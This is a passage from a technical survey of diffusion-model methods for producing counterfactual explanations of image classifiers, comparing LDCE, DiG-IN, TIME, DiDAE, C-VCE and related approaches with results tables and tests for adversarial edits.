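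LDCE uses the diffusion model's class direction only to select parts of the classifier's gradient. DVCE instead mixes a robust classifier's gradient into the edit. Farid and colleagues found that this gradient was more than 60° away from the gradient of the classifier being explained in about 98% of cases.

The filter can still let some adversarial noise through. Stable Diffusion stores four numbers at each position, and two unrelated directions in four dimensions fall within a 50° threshold by chance about 12% of the time. Step 5 then rescales whatever remains to a fixed length, which amplifies the surviving noise.

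The filter also accepts only changes that the diffusion model already associates with the class. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's caption in the corner of the image. Stable Diffusion is unlikely to draw a caption when given the prompt "a photo of a horse", so the filter would probably remove that part of the gradient and the explanation would miss the shortcut. If the classifier relies on grass instead, the edit may well show it, because horses often stand on grass in web photographs too.

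### How LDCE performs

Farid and colleagues used LDCE to explain how an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran it with the text-to-image model and also with a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet's class labels. The sparse counterfactuals in the table are for a robust ResNet-50 instead.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse counterfactuals | 83.8% | 22.4 | 28.4 |
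| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 | 29.0 |
| LDCE without the filter | 98.4% | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| LDCE, ImageNet model | 83.1% | 14.0 | 19.3 |
| LDCE, text-to-image model | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.5 |

With the filter, about one edit in seven no longer flipped the label. Those flips may have depended on adversarial patterns, or on real features that the diffusion model does not link to the target class. The flip rate does not distinguish between these cases. The text-to-image version's images were also hardly more realistic than those from LDCE without the filter.

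LDCE took 39 seconds per image in batches of four, compared with 184 for ACE. Farid and colleagues also report that LDCE beat ACE on nearly every measure for the three usual pairs of ImageNet classes. But the text-to-image version had a worse split FID than ACE with L2 on all three pairs, and its edited images were less similar to the originals. Some edits were blurry, and others distorted people's faces and bodies.

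Later methods that also work on compressed images have done better than LDCE. The table compares the text-to-image version of LDCE with ECED, which attacks the classifier through Stable Diffusion, and CLEAR, which adjusts its editing region at every step.

| Pair | Flip rate, LDCE | Flip rate, ECED | Flip rate, CLEAR | Split FID, LDCE | Split FID, ECED | Split FID, CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
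| Zebra and sorrel | 81% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 107.2 | 97.8 | 31.3 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 98% | 100% | 100% | 117.0 | 76.6 | 35.5 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 99% | 100% | 100% | 162.4 | 71.2 | 42.1 |

CLEAR leads partly because it pastes the original pixels back outside the edited region. It also uses one generator trained on ImageNet and a different one for faces, so it lacks the convenience of a single model for every dataset.

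Zeng and colleagues also tested whether CLEAR should remove the part of the classifier's guidance that opposes the generator or only weaken it. For smiles, removing all of it gave a flip rate of 95.6% and an FID of 3.66, while keeping all of it gave 99.7% and 4.47. Weakening it in proportion to the conflict gave 99.6% and 2.18, and kept 83% to 89% of it across their tasks. A strict cut-off may therefore discard useful guidance, although this experiment did not test LDCE's own filter.

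### Classification errors that LDCE revealed

Farid and colleagues also took photographs that the ResNet-50 had misclassified and edited them towards the correct class. In a photograph of a young bald eagle, the edit added the white head that these birds develop only as adults. Other edits suggested that the network mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes.

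The prompt "a photo of a bald eagle" would itself make a white head more likely, so the edit alone is weak evidence about the classifier. The researchers therefore collected 50 real photographs from the internet for each type of error. The classifier got 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted spoons and 48% of the closed-toe sandals wrong. These results confirm that it struggles with such objects, but they don't show which feature causes the errors, since young eagles differ from adults in more than their heads.

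They then added half of the new photographs to the training data and retrained the network's last layer. The error rates on the other half fell by 40%, 32% and 16%.

### Optimising the whole denoising process

LDCE gives the classifier a one-step estimate of the clean image, while *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) gives it the finished image. *DiG-IN* uses a version of Stable Diffusion's sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the same inputs always produce the same image. The inputs are the starting noise, the encoded prompt, and the encoded empty prompt that the model uses for its prediction without text. Both encodings can change between denoising steps.

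The program runs all the denoising steps, computes a loss on the final image and calculates the gradient of that loss with respect to these inputs. It then uses the gradient to adjust the inputs and generates the image again, keeping the diffusion model's weights fixed. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them as needed.

To make a counterfactual, DiG-IN works as follows:

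1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. The program searches for starting noise and empty-prompt encodings that reproduce the photograph.
3. It replaces the original class name in the caption with the target class, such as "cat". To preserve the layout, it reuses the original cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture.
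4. The maps for the original class name show roughly where the object is. The program picks five points there and gives them to a segmentation model, which outlines the object.
5. Over 20 rounds, the program adjusts the inputs to maximise

log p_f(y′ | x′) − w₁ · ‖(1 − S_z) ⊙ (z₀ − E(x))‖² − w₂ · ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x′ − x)‖²

Here p_f is the probability given by the classifier being explained, S is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and S_z is the same mask at the resolution of the compressed image. E(x) is the compressed original image, and z₀ is the compressed version of the edited image x′. Both penalties apply only to the background, so the edit can change the object's colour and shape freely.

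As in ACE, backpropagating through a diffusion model makes it harder for the optimization to produce adversarial changes. As a further safeguard, DiG-IN takes 16 random crops of the generated image, adds noise to each and averages the loss over them. In one example, the averaged gradient was concentrated on a finch, while the ordinary gradient was scattered noise.

Replacing the class name changes the picture before the classifier has any influence. In one example, changing "Walker hound" to "redbone", another breed of dog, left the classifier's probability of "redbone" at 0%, and the optimisation then raised it to 99%. Optimisation using the classifier is therefore needed to change its prediction, though some of the visible change may come from the new name. When Augustin and colleagues explained four ImageNet classifiers with the same photographs, the edits differed between classifiers,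 sometimes strongly.

The researchers compared DiG-IN with DVCE in a user study with 30 participants and 30 photographs. They selected the photographs at random from more than 3,000, after excluding cases where either method failed to raise the target class's probability to at least 80%.

| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
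| Changes mainly the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

In the remaining 22.5% of comparisons, participants rated the two edits as equal. All the questions concern the quality of the edits, and none tests whether participants understood the classifier better. A text-to-image model could score well on the first two questions without using the classifier.

Some edits fail because Stable Diffusion has not learned what the class name means. For example, it generated a person for "Clumber", which is a breed of spaniel.

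The background penalty also hides any shortcut in the background. To look for them, Augustin and colleagues reversed the mask so that the background could change but the object stayed fixed. They then raised or lowered the activity of a single neuron in the classifier's last layers. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activity added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" rose and fell sharply. In a similar test with a combination of neurons, changing only the surface of the water made the classifier label a picture of a fireboat as "great white shark".

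### Images on which two classifiers disagree

The same optimisation can compare two classifiers, f and g, by searching for an image that maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

In this case, the program starts from random noise instead of a photograph to edit, and its prompt is "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. A typical image of the class scores poorly if both classifiers recognise it, so the search has to find an image for which their outputs differ.

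Augustin and colleagues first compared a robust classifier with an ordinary one of the same design. The images that only the robust classifier recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This agrees with earlier evidence that robust classifiers rely more on shape than on texture.

They then tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that fits it best. The search found that CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a metal spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". In each case, the picture matched only some of the words in the class name or matched them in the wrong combination.

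To check whether the errors also occurred with real photographs, the researchers searched a large web collection for similar images. They found many examples of the bridge and spoon errors. CLIP also labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge". The evidence for waffles was weaker, because the second classifier also misclassified some real photographs of waffles.

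### Learning a word for each class

LDCE and DiG-IN need the gradients of the classifier they explain, which many commercial systems don't provide. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced TIME, which needs only the classifier's predictions.

TIME relies on textual inversion, a technique for teaching a text-to-image model a new word. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A program invents a word and trains its embedding to help the model predict the noise in a chosen set of images. Nothing else in the model changes. TIME uses this technique as follows:

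1. It trains a context word on all the images in the classifier's training set, without labels. The word captures what they have in common, such as being close-up portraits.
2. For each class, it collects the images that the classifier assigns to that class and trains a class word on them, in a prompt that also contains the context word.
3. It runs the denoising process backwards on the photograph, with the word for the original class in the prompt. This produces a noisy image from which the model can recover the photograph almost exactly. To limit the edit, it stops after 25 to 35 of 50 steps.
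4. It denoises that image with the word for the target class instead.
5. If the label does not flip, it tries again with more steps or stronger guidance.

In step 4, the noise prediction is

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(target prompt) − w · ε(original prompt)

where w sets the strength of the guidance. Classifier-free guidance normally subtracts the prediction for an empty prompt. Subtracting the prediction for the original class pushes the image away from that class and raised the flip rate for smiles from 75.9% to 92.9% in a test on 1,000 faces. Replacing the context word with a generic description lowered it to 73.9%.

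TIME does not follow the classifier's gradient, so it cannot tailor faint noise to the classifier. However, its class words capture whatever the selected images have in common. If people whom the classifier labels "old" wear glasses more often, the edit may add glasses even if glasses do not affect the classifier's output. Two very accurate classifiers would also sort the training images almost identically, so TIME would learn nearly the same words for both, even if the classifiers relied on different features.

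The table compares TIME and LDCE with two methods that use diffusion models trained on faces. All four explain the same CelebA-HQ classifiers, but Farid and colleagues did not report flip rates for LDCE on these tasks.

| Measure | DiME | ACE, L1 | TIME | LDCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, smile | 97.0% | 95.0% | 97.1% | – |
| Flip rate, age | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.9% | – |
| Split FID, smile | 27.7 | 20.2 | 23.8 | 25.8 |
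| Split FID, age | 27.8 | 21.7 | 32.9 | 25.6 |
| Same person, smile | 96.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Same person, age | 95.0% | 99.6% | 79.3% | 98.0% |
| Attributes changed, smile | 2.63 | 1.56 | 2.97 | 2.44 |
| Attributes changed, age | 2.10 | 1.53 | 4.19 | 2.12 |
| COUT, smile | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| COUT, age | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

TIME comes close to the gradient-based methods for smiles. ACE's lead in realism depends on copying pixels from the original image, since its split FID rises to 36.8 without that step. TIME took 45 seconds per image, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME.

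For age, however, TIME changed about four attributes per face, and the face-recognition network failed to match one in five edited faces to the originals. The class word may have picked up features that merely correlate with age, but TIME also started from noisier images for age than for smiles, which leaves less of the original face.

TIME did worst on the driving decisions from BDD100k street scenes. It flipped 81.8% of the decisions, compared with 99.9% for ACE, and changed most of the scene. Some edits from "stop" to "go" removed red lights and added motion blur, but so much else changed that a viewer cannot tell which change mattered. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that such tasks need specialised methods.

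### Language models that propose the edits

Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, object that edits like these are hard to put into words. If Stable Diffusion adds a blob that looks like a bus and the label flips, the classifier may have recognised a bus or merely reacted to the changed pixels. Their method lists the possible edits in words before it draws anything:

1. The program takes the annotated objects in a photograph and finds the image in the target class whose objects are most similar.
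2. It computes the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of objects into the other. Replacing one object with another costs more if their names are further apart in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning.
3. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, looks at the current image and chooses the next edit from the set. The program can instead start with the edits that most often separate the two classes across the dataset.
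4. Segmentation models mark the region, and Stable Diffusion repaints it.
5. The classifier labels the result. The program stops if the label has flipped and otherwise returns to step 3.

Applying the whole set of edits produces the same list of objects as in an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class, but the two images still differ, so the label may not flip. In one street scene, the program removed the car that blocked the road. People and a vision-language model acting as the classifier then judged it safe to go. A convolutional network kept the label "stop" until many more edits had heavily altered the picture. Spanos and colleagues call the final image an adversarial example. The failed edits may be more informative, because they suggest that the car was not the reason the network classified the scene as "stop".

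Motzkus and Schmid (2025) take concepts from the classifier being explained, use them to guide a diffusion model, and control where in the image each concept changes.

A language model can also design the whole experiment. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA proposes a feature that a classifier might rely on, then generates or edits images to test the idea. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of images of the object, one with the feature and one without. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too similar, SAIA revises its conclusion and runs new experiments.

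To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 object recognisers with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. A language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods and judged SAIA's closer to the truth in about 60% of cases when the dependency was strong. Random choices would give 50%, so the lead is modest.

The difference was larger for recognisers that depended on two features. When both features had to be present, SAIA found both in 80% of cases, while a similar agent that did not check its conclusions never did. When either feature was enough, SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding one. A single counterfactual can likewise reveal one feature and miss the other.

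SAIA also found dependencies in widely used models. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8, which detects objects in street scenes, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) uses a related approach for vision-language models that explain their own answers. The model answers a question about a picture and gives a visual feature as the reason. A language model then writes an instruction for the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext to change that feature while keeping the question relevant. If the answer stays the same after the edit, the explanation was probably wrong.

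Unlike a gradient search, these approaches test only features that a language model proposes and an image generator can draw. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They attribute SAIA's worse results on recognisers with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men, to the language model's learned associations. A faint watermark or slight colour cast in a hospital's slides would be even harder to find, because the agent would have to propose it as a hypothesis before testing it.

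## Editing along directions in a feature space

A program can take the features to test from a network's internal representation of images, instead of using a language model to choose them. It encodes a photograph as a list of numbers, moves that list in a chosen direction, decodes the result into a new image and checks whether the classifier's label has changed.

Editing along a direction in feature space leaves little room for adversarial noise, because the program cannot adjust each pixel separately. Once the direction is fixed, it can vary only how far to move. However, it can find only changes that the representation can express. If a classifier relies on a faint watermark that the encoder does not capture, no direction will remove the watermark.

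### Diffusion autoencoders

The method requires a representation that a decoder can turn back into the same photograph. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder together with a diffusion model. The encoder summarises the image in a semantic code of 512 numbers, which the diffusion model uses when predicting the noise.

The code is too short to hold every detail, so a second code stores the rest. To obtain it, the program runs the denoising process backwards from the photograph to an array of noise, as TIME does. The denoising step adds no fresh noise:

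xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

The step mixes the denoised estimate x̂₀ and the predicted noise ε̂ in the proportions for the next lower noise level. Decoding both codes gives back almost exactly the same photograph.

When Preechakul and colleagues kept the semantic code and replaced the noise code with random noise, only minor details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. They trained a linear classifier on the semantic codes of smiling and unsmiling faces. Moving a code along the direction of that classifier's weight vector added or removed a smile and left most of the face unchanged.

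### One direction for a whole dataset

That direction came from human labels. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, looked for directions that change the decision of a given classifier, using only its outputs:

1. The program encodes one source photograph and keeps its noise code fixed.
2. It makes thousands of small random changes to the semantic code and decodes each one. For every image, it records the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from the original.
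3. It trains a small network to predict these two numbers from the semantic code.
4. The gradient of this network gives a direction that lowers the score for the original class while keeping the image similar.
5. For any other photograph, the program tries 128 distances along the same direction and keeps the best result.

A direction found from a single face flipped nearly all the labels in the dataset. The table compares its results with those published for ACE with L1 on CelebA-HQ.

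| Measure | ACE, smile | One direction, smile | ACE, age | One direction, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 95.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| FID | 3.21 | 7.26 | 5.31 | 9.47 |
| Split FID | 20.2 | 7.94 | 21.7 | 10.1 |
| Attributes changed | 1.56 | 2.84 | 1.53 | 4.51 |
| COUT | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Which method is better depends on which of the two realism measures is used. Sobieski and Biecek computed split FID with four subsets of images instead of two halves, so the values in that row are not directly comparable. On chest X-rays, editing along a single direction flipped 75% to 91% of labels, depending on the finding.

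Such directions can be hard to interpret. The age direction changed the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, and Sobieski and Biecek found it difficult to name one attribute that it changed in every face. Directions computed from five different source photographs flipped labels at almost the same rate but altered the faces in visibly different ways. Further directions, taken from the small network's second derivatives, also changed different features, and the best of these for smiles flipped 91% of labels.

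The method also produces a heatmap meant to show which changes mattered. At each step along the direction, it divides the change in the classifier's score by the change in a pixel, then adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the pixel's total change. Every pixel that changes at a steady rate therefore gets the same value, so the heatmap cannot reliably separate changes that affected the decision from those that merely happened alongside them.

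One experiment also suggests that a fixed direction does not guarantee a meaningful edit. Edits made with an autoencoder trained only on CelebA faces flipped 88% to 91% of an ordinary ResNet-50's labels on three ImageNet tasks, including banjo to acoustic guitar. Sobieski and Biecek take this as evidence that the method still works on unfamiliar images. But a model of faces is unlikely to have learned how a banjo differs from a guitar, and Preechakul and colleagues warn that codes may lose their meaning for images unlike the training data. Some of the flips may come from a pattern that changes the classifier's output on many photographs without depicting the target class.

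### Why one direction mixes several features

Even a meaningful direction may combine several features. In an invented example, a representation has two components, blondness and femaleness, and each ranges from −1 to 1 in real photographs. A classifier has learned to use both, and it labels a face "blond" when the following score is positive:

3 · blondness + 2 · femaleness

An image of a blond woman, with blondness 0.8 and femaleness 0.6, has a score of 3.6. The shortest move that brings the score to zero goes against the weights (3, 2), changing blondness by −0.83 and femaleness by −0.55. The decoded image shows a person with darker hair who also looks more masculine, so a viewer cannot tell which change the classifier responded to. If women in the dataset wear more make-up, the make-up may fade too.

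Changing one component at a time separates their effects. Lowering blondness alone to −1 gives a score of −1.8, so the label flips. Lowering femaleness alone to −1 gives a score of 0.4, so the label stays "blond", but the large drop shows that the classifier also uses gender.

### Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method called Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders, or DiDAE. It explains a classifier in six steps:

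1. **Encode.** A large pretrained network turns the photograph into a list of numbers z. For faces, this is the image encoder of CLIP. Its weights stay frozen, and only the diffusion decoder needs training.
2. **Read the components.** A dictionary supplies a set of directions vₖ, and the program computes how far z extends along each, which gives the coefficients cₖ.
3. **Choose the side.** A linear copy of the classifier, P(z) = w · z + b, shows whether raising or lowering cₖ moves the score towards the other class.
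4. **Move to the edge of the data.** The program replaces cₖ with c′ₖ, the lowest or highest value of that coefficient in a set of validation images:

   z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) · vₖ

5. **Invert the photograph.** The program makes a noised copy of the photograph at every noise level. For each denoising step, it stores the noise that would turn one copy into the next.
6. **Decode.** It repeats the denoising with the stored noise but with z′ in place of z.

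If z′ equals z, step 6 returns the original photograph, so any change in the output comes from the edit. The program computes no gradients, and it inverts each photograph once and reuses the result for every direction.

The dictionary determines what counts as one feature. With labelled images, Bender and colleagues choose perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, they can use the directions in which the representations vary most. On the artificial Square dataset, these directions recovered the brightness of the square and of the background but mixed up the square's horizontal and vertical positions. A third option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few directions out of thousands.

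Step 4 replaces a less cautious rule from an earlier version of the method, which *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presented in January. That version could move along a direction until the linear score had exactly the opposite sign. In the example above, this would take femaleness from 0.6 to −3, far beyond any real face. The new rule keeps each coefficient within its observed range but does not guarantee a realistic combination of coefficients.

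The dictionary also limits what the method can find. For the main CelebA results, it contained only two labelled directions, "blond hair" and "male", so the method could not show separately whether the classifier relied on make-up.

### Checking each edit

DiDAE can also search a large dictionary for the directions that a classifier uses. It first fits the linear copy with a penalty that leaves only a few directions as candidates. For each photograph and candidate, it then applies three tests:

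- The edit must be large enough to flip the linear copy, which requires |c′ₖ − cₖ| ≥ |P(z) / (w · vₖ)|.
- The real classifier must change its decision on the decoded image.
- When the encoder processes the decoded image, the coefficient cₖ must have moved in the intended direction.

An edit that passes all three is a verified flip, and the program ranks directions by how many verified flips they produce. Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They had filtered its training photographs so that the dictionary's water-jet direction was active in every fireboat image and in no lifeboat image.

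| Direction | Flips of the linear copy | Flips of the real classifier | Verified flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water jet | 444 | 109 | 92 |
| "Hertfordshire" | 309 | – | 4 |

An automatic tool had named the second direction. Based on the linear copy alone, this direction seemed to be the classifier's second most important feature, but hardly any of its edits passed the check. The check guards against errors in both the copy and the decoder.

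Editing an image along a feature direction may change the intended coefficient only slightly, and may also change other parts of the image. In a test on railway cars, edits along a direction for tracks often redrew the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this happens because ImageNet classes contain many kinds of scene with no gradual path between them, whereas faces all resemble each other.

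### Speed and quality

The check for verified flips applies only when DiDAE ranks a dictionary. To compare DiDAE with other methods, Bender and colleagues used each method to explain an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on data with a strong shortcut. In CelebA-Blond, gender predicts hair colour, and in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images, the hospital predicts whether the tissue contains a tumour.

The main competitor was the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which follows gradients through a smoothed copy of the classifier. The table also includes a diffusion autoencoder that uses one direction per classifier. It reports non-adversarial rate and diversity, as in the ablation of SCE, and three further measures:

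- Confirmed flips are the non-adversarial flips as a share of all photographs, including those whose label did not flip.
- Sparsity is 100% when an edit changes only one of two measured features, such as hair colour and gender.
- Cue match is high when the edits favour the classifier's stronger cue about as often as its decisions do.

| Dataset and method | Confirmed flips | Non-adversarial rate | Diversity | Sparsity | Cue match | Images per second |
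|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Blond, one direction | 53.6% | 95.4% | 0% | 20.8% | 24.0% | 15.6 |
| CelebA-Blond, SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 22.8% | 29.5% | 77.9% | 0.02 |
| CelebA-Blond, DiDAE | 58.9% | 82.7% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 72.3% | 14.3 |
| Camelyon17, one direction | 41.8% | 63.3% | 0% | 16.4% | 88.1% | 1.07 |
| Camelyon17, SCE | 43.0% | 78.9% | 0% | 16.3% | 76.4% | 0.02 |
| Camelyon17, DiDAE | 58.3% | 61.7% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 0.35 |

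Bender and colleagues describe DiDAE as up to 2,000 times as fast as the best earlier methods. That figure comes from Square, where the images are only 64 by 64 pixels and DiDAE made about 48 edits per second. On CelebA-Blond, it was about 700 times as fast as SCE. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, it was 17 times as fast as SCE but slightly slower than FastDiME, which does use gradients. These figures exclude the time needed to train the diffusion models.

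SCE's gradient search flipped far more labels than DiDAE on CelebA-Blond. This may be because, as in the two-component example, a classifier that relies on both hair colour and gender still has evidence for the original class when only one of them changes, so a clear and correct edit may not flip the label. SCE can change whatever combination is needed, which also explains why its edits are less sparse. However, when Bender and colleagues looked at sixteen randomly chosen faces, they saw that many of SCE's flips came from masks and textures that did not look like a natural face. Retraining the classifier on DiDAE's edits also corrected its shortcut better than retraining on SCE's.

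DiDAE's lead in diversity and sparsity on CelebA-Blond comes partly from the test's design, because the network that measured hair colour and gender was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary. On tissue images, where the dictionary used no labels, the lead was much smaller. DiDAE's share of confirmed flips on Camelyon17 varied by about ten percentage points across four runs, while SCE was run only once.

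On Square, DiDAE's share of confirmed flips rose from 17.5% in the January version to 81.9%. The new step-size rule may have helped, but SCE's score also rose between the two papers, from 36.0% to 92.1%, so the test must have changed too.

### A concept layer inside the diffusion model

While DiDAE takes its directions from a separate encoder, C-VCE, which Oueslati and colleagues introduced in July 2026, builds named features into the diffusion model itself. Halfway through the denoiser, a concept layer estimates the probability of each attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". The rest of the denoiser uses these probabilities to predict the noise. The network learns to predict the noise and the dataset's attribute labels together.

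To add a smile, the program compresses the photograph, adds noise and sets "smiling" to 1 in the concept layer. At each step, it predicts the noise twice, once with this setting and once with the layer's own estimates, then amplifies the difference between the two predictions, as TIME does with its two prompts.

A mask confines the edit to places where the gradient of the attribute's probability is large. Everywhere else, the program replaces the predicted noise with

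(xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

where x is the compressed original. This is exactly the noise that separates the current image from the original, so removing it leads back to the original.

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a latent-diffusion version of DVCE by adding smiles to CelebA faces. They measured the flip rate with a separate classifier. "Detector failures" are edits after which a standard face detector no longer found a face.

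| Measure | Latent DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| L1 distance | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| L2 distance | 0.0428 | 0.0389 |
| Same person | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Detector failures | 3.84% | 2.44% |
| Split FID | 11.65 | 11.42 |

C-VCE stayed closer to the original pixels and damaged fewer faces, but it flipped slightly fewer labels. The difference in realism is small.

The methods differed much more when the task was to add a beard to a woman's face, a combination that is rare in CelebA. Latent DVCE flipped 74.8% of labels, often with visible artefacts, while C-VCE flipped 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues interpret C-VCE's low rate as faithfulness to the data. It is a limitation when studying an outside classifier, because C-VCE cannot show how that classifier would label a bearded woman.

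The smile results do not explain the outside classifier either, because its gradient does not determine the change. The user sets the attribute, and the diffusion model draws what it has learned to associate with it. In the paper's overview diagram, the mask comes from an outside classifier, but the training section describes only the internal one. An outside classifier would at most influence where the edit happens. If one classifier recognised smiles from the teeth and another from the cheeks, C-VCE would produce the same smile for both when given the same mask, and both labels would probably flip.

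C-VCE is therefore closer to an explanation of its own concept layer, though an incomplete one. Setting "smiling" to 1 overrides the layer's estimate, so the edit shows how the second half of the denoiser draws a smile, but not which parts of a photograph lead the layer to detect one. To connect the method to an outside classifier, researchers could train the concept layer on that classifier's predictions instead of the dataset's labels. The edits would then reflect what the classifier labels as a smile, including any features that merely tend to occur with one.

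## Tests of whether an edit is adversarial

Denoisers, robust gradients, masks and feature directions all make adversarial edits harder to find, but none of them rules such edits out, so researchers also need to test the finished images. The measures that most papers report cannot detect adversarial edits. For example, Augustin and colleagues show a nearly invisible edit of a ladybug that the classifier labelled "weevil" with a probability of 99%. A set of edits like this one would score well on the usual measures, with a flip rate near 100% and a very small pixel distance. Its FID would be close to zero because the edited images are almost identical to the originals, and its split FID would be about the same as for unedited photographs.

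In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) compared three ways of making counterfactuals: plain gradient descent on pixels, a gradient search guided by an autoencoder, and an invertible generative model that makes larger and more realistic changes. Most measures of counterfactual quality worked as intended on simple datasets. On a more complex one, several could not separate good counterfactuals from bad ones, and tiny, adversarial-looking changes often got the better scores.

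They suggest that the network supplying FID's features may filter out tiny changes, or that the changes may be too small to affect the features' means and covariances. FID also compares two sets of images without checking which edit belongs to which photograph, so a generator that ignored its input could score well.

A measure designed for counterfactuals, IM1, had the same weakness. It uses two autoencoders, one trained on images of the target class and the other on images of the original class, and compares how well they rebuild the edited image x′:

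IM1(x′) = ‖x′ − A_target(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − A_original(x′)‖²

A low value on this autoencoder-based metric should mean that the edited image resembles the target class. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that tiny changes could still score well, presumably because they add almost no reconstruction error even when the autoencoders fail to reproduce them.

Replacing pixel distance with a distance between network features doesn't necessarily help. Zaher and colleagues point out that the features of an ordinary network inherit its adversarial weaknesses, so a search with a powerful generator can exploit the distance measure as well as the classifier. The October 2026 benchmark by Bender and colleagues leaves out FID, LPIPS, face-recognition scores and pixel distance. They argue that scoring by distance favors edits that spread many slight changes over the image, whereas a readable counterfactual changes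 one factor clearly.

### Testing edits on other classifiers

A more direct test is to run the edited image through a classifier that was not used to make it. Adversarial noise is often specific to one network, while a visible change to the animal or the face should affect other networks too. On this assumption, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score, which is the share of edits that the explained classifier and a second, separately trained one label the same way.

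They also proposed the Label Variation Score for datasets with several labels per image. It uses a separate classifier for each label and measures how much each classifier's output changes between the original image and the edit. If an edit adds make-up to a face, the output for "wearing lipstick" may change, but the output for "smiling" should stay the same. The score cannot detect changes to attributes that nobody has labelled.

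Väth and colleagues applied the oracle idea to diffusion methods on a large scale. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of six classes and edited each photograph towards 11 target classes, which gave 3,300 edits. They repeated this for seven classifiers and four versions of DVCE-style guidance, with and without the cone projection and the denoised estimate, for a total of 92,400 images.

Oracle target accuracy is the share of edits that a second classifier, the oracle, assigns to the target class. Some researchers use it instead of the oracle score, which also counts edits that the explained classifier and the oracle both assign to some third class, even though that agreement doesn't make an edit valid.

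The table gives results for each source class's most similar target, such as "leopard" for a cheetah, based on 300 edits per classifier in each version. The ranges cover the other trained classifiers the researchers used as oracles. The U-Net is a classifier trained on noisy images, and SimCLR is a network that learned its features without labels.

| Explained classifier | Flip rate, cone | Flip rate, no cone | Oracle target accuracy, cone | Oracle target accuracy, no cone |
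|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| U-Net | 99% | 95% | 36–57% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 57% | 7–20% | 1–3% |

Other classifiers recognised the target class in about 70% of the edits made for the robust network, but for most of the other networks the figure was below 50%. Removing the cone projection lowered this figure by 26 to 39 percentage points for AlexNet, the U-Net, ConvNeXt and Swin. It made no difference for the robust network, because the projection uses that network's own gradient.

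Results vary widely between source classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points for those four networks. Gaps of a few points between these networks' averages therefore mean little, but the gap between the robust network and the rest is large, and the cone also has a large effect.

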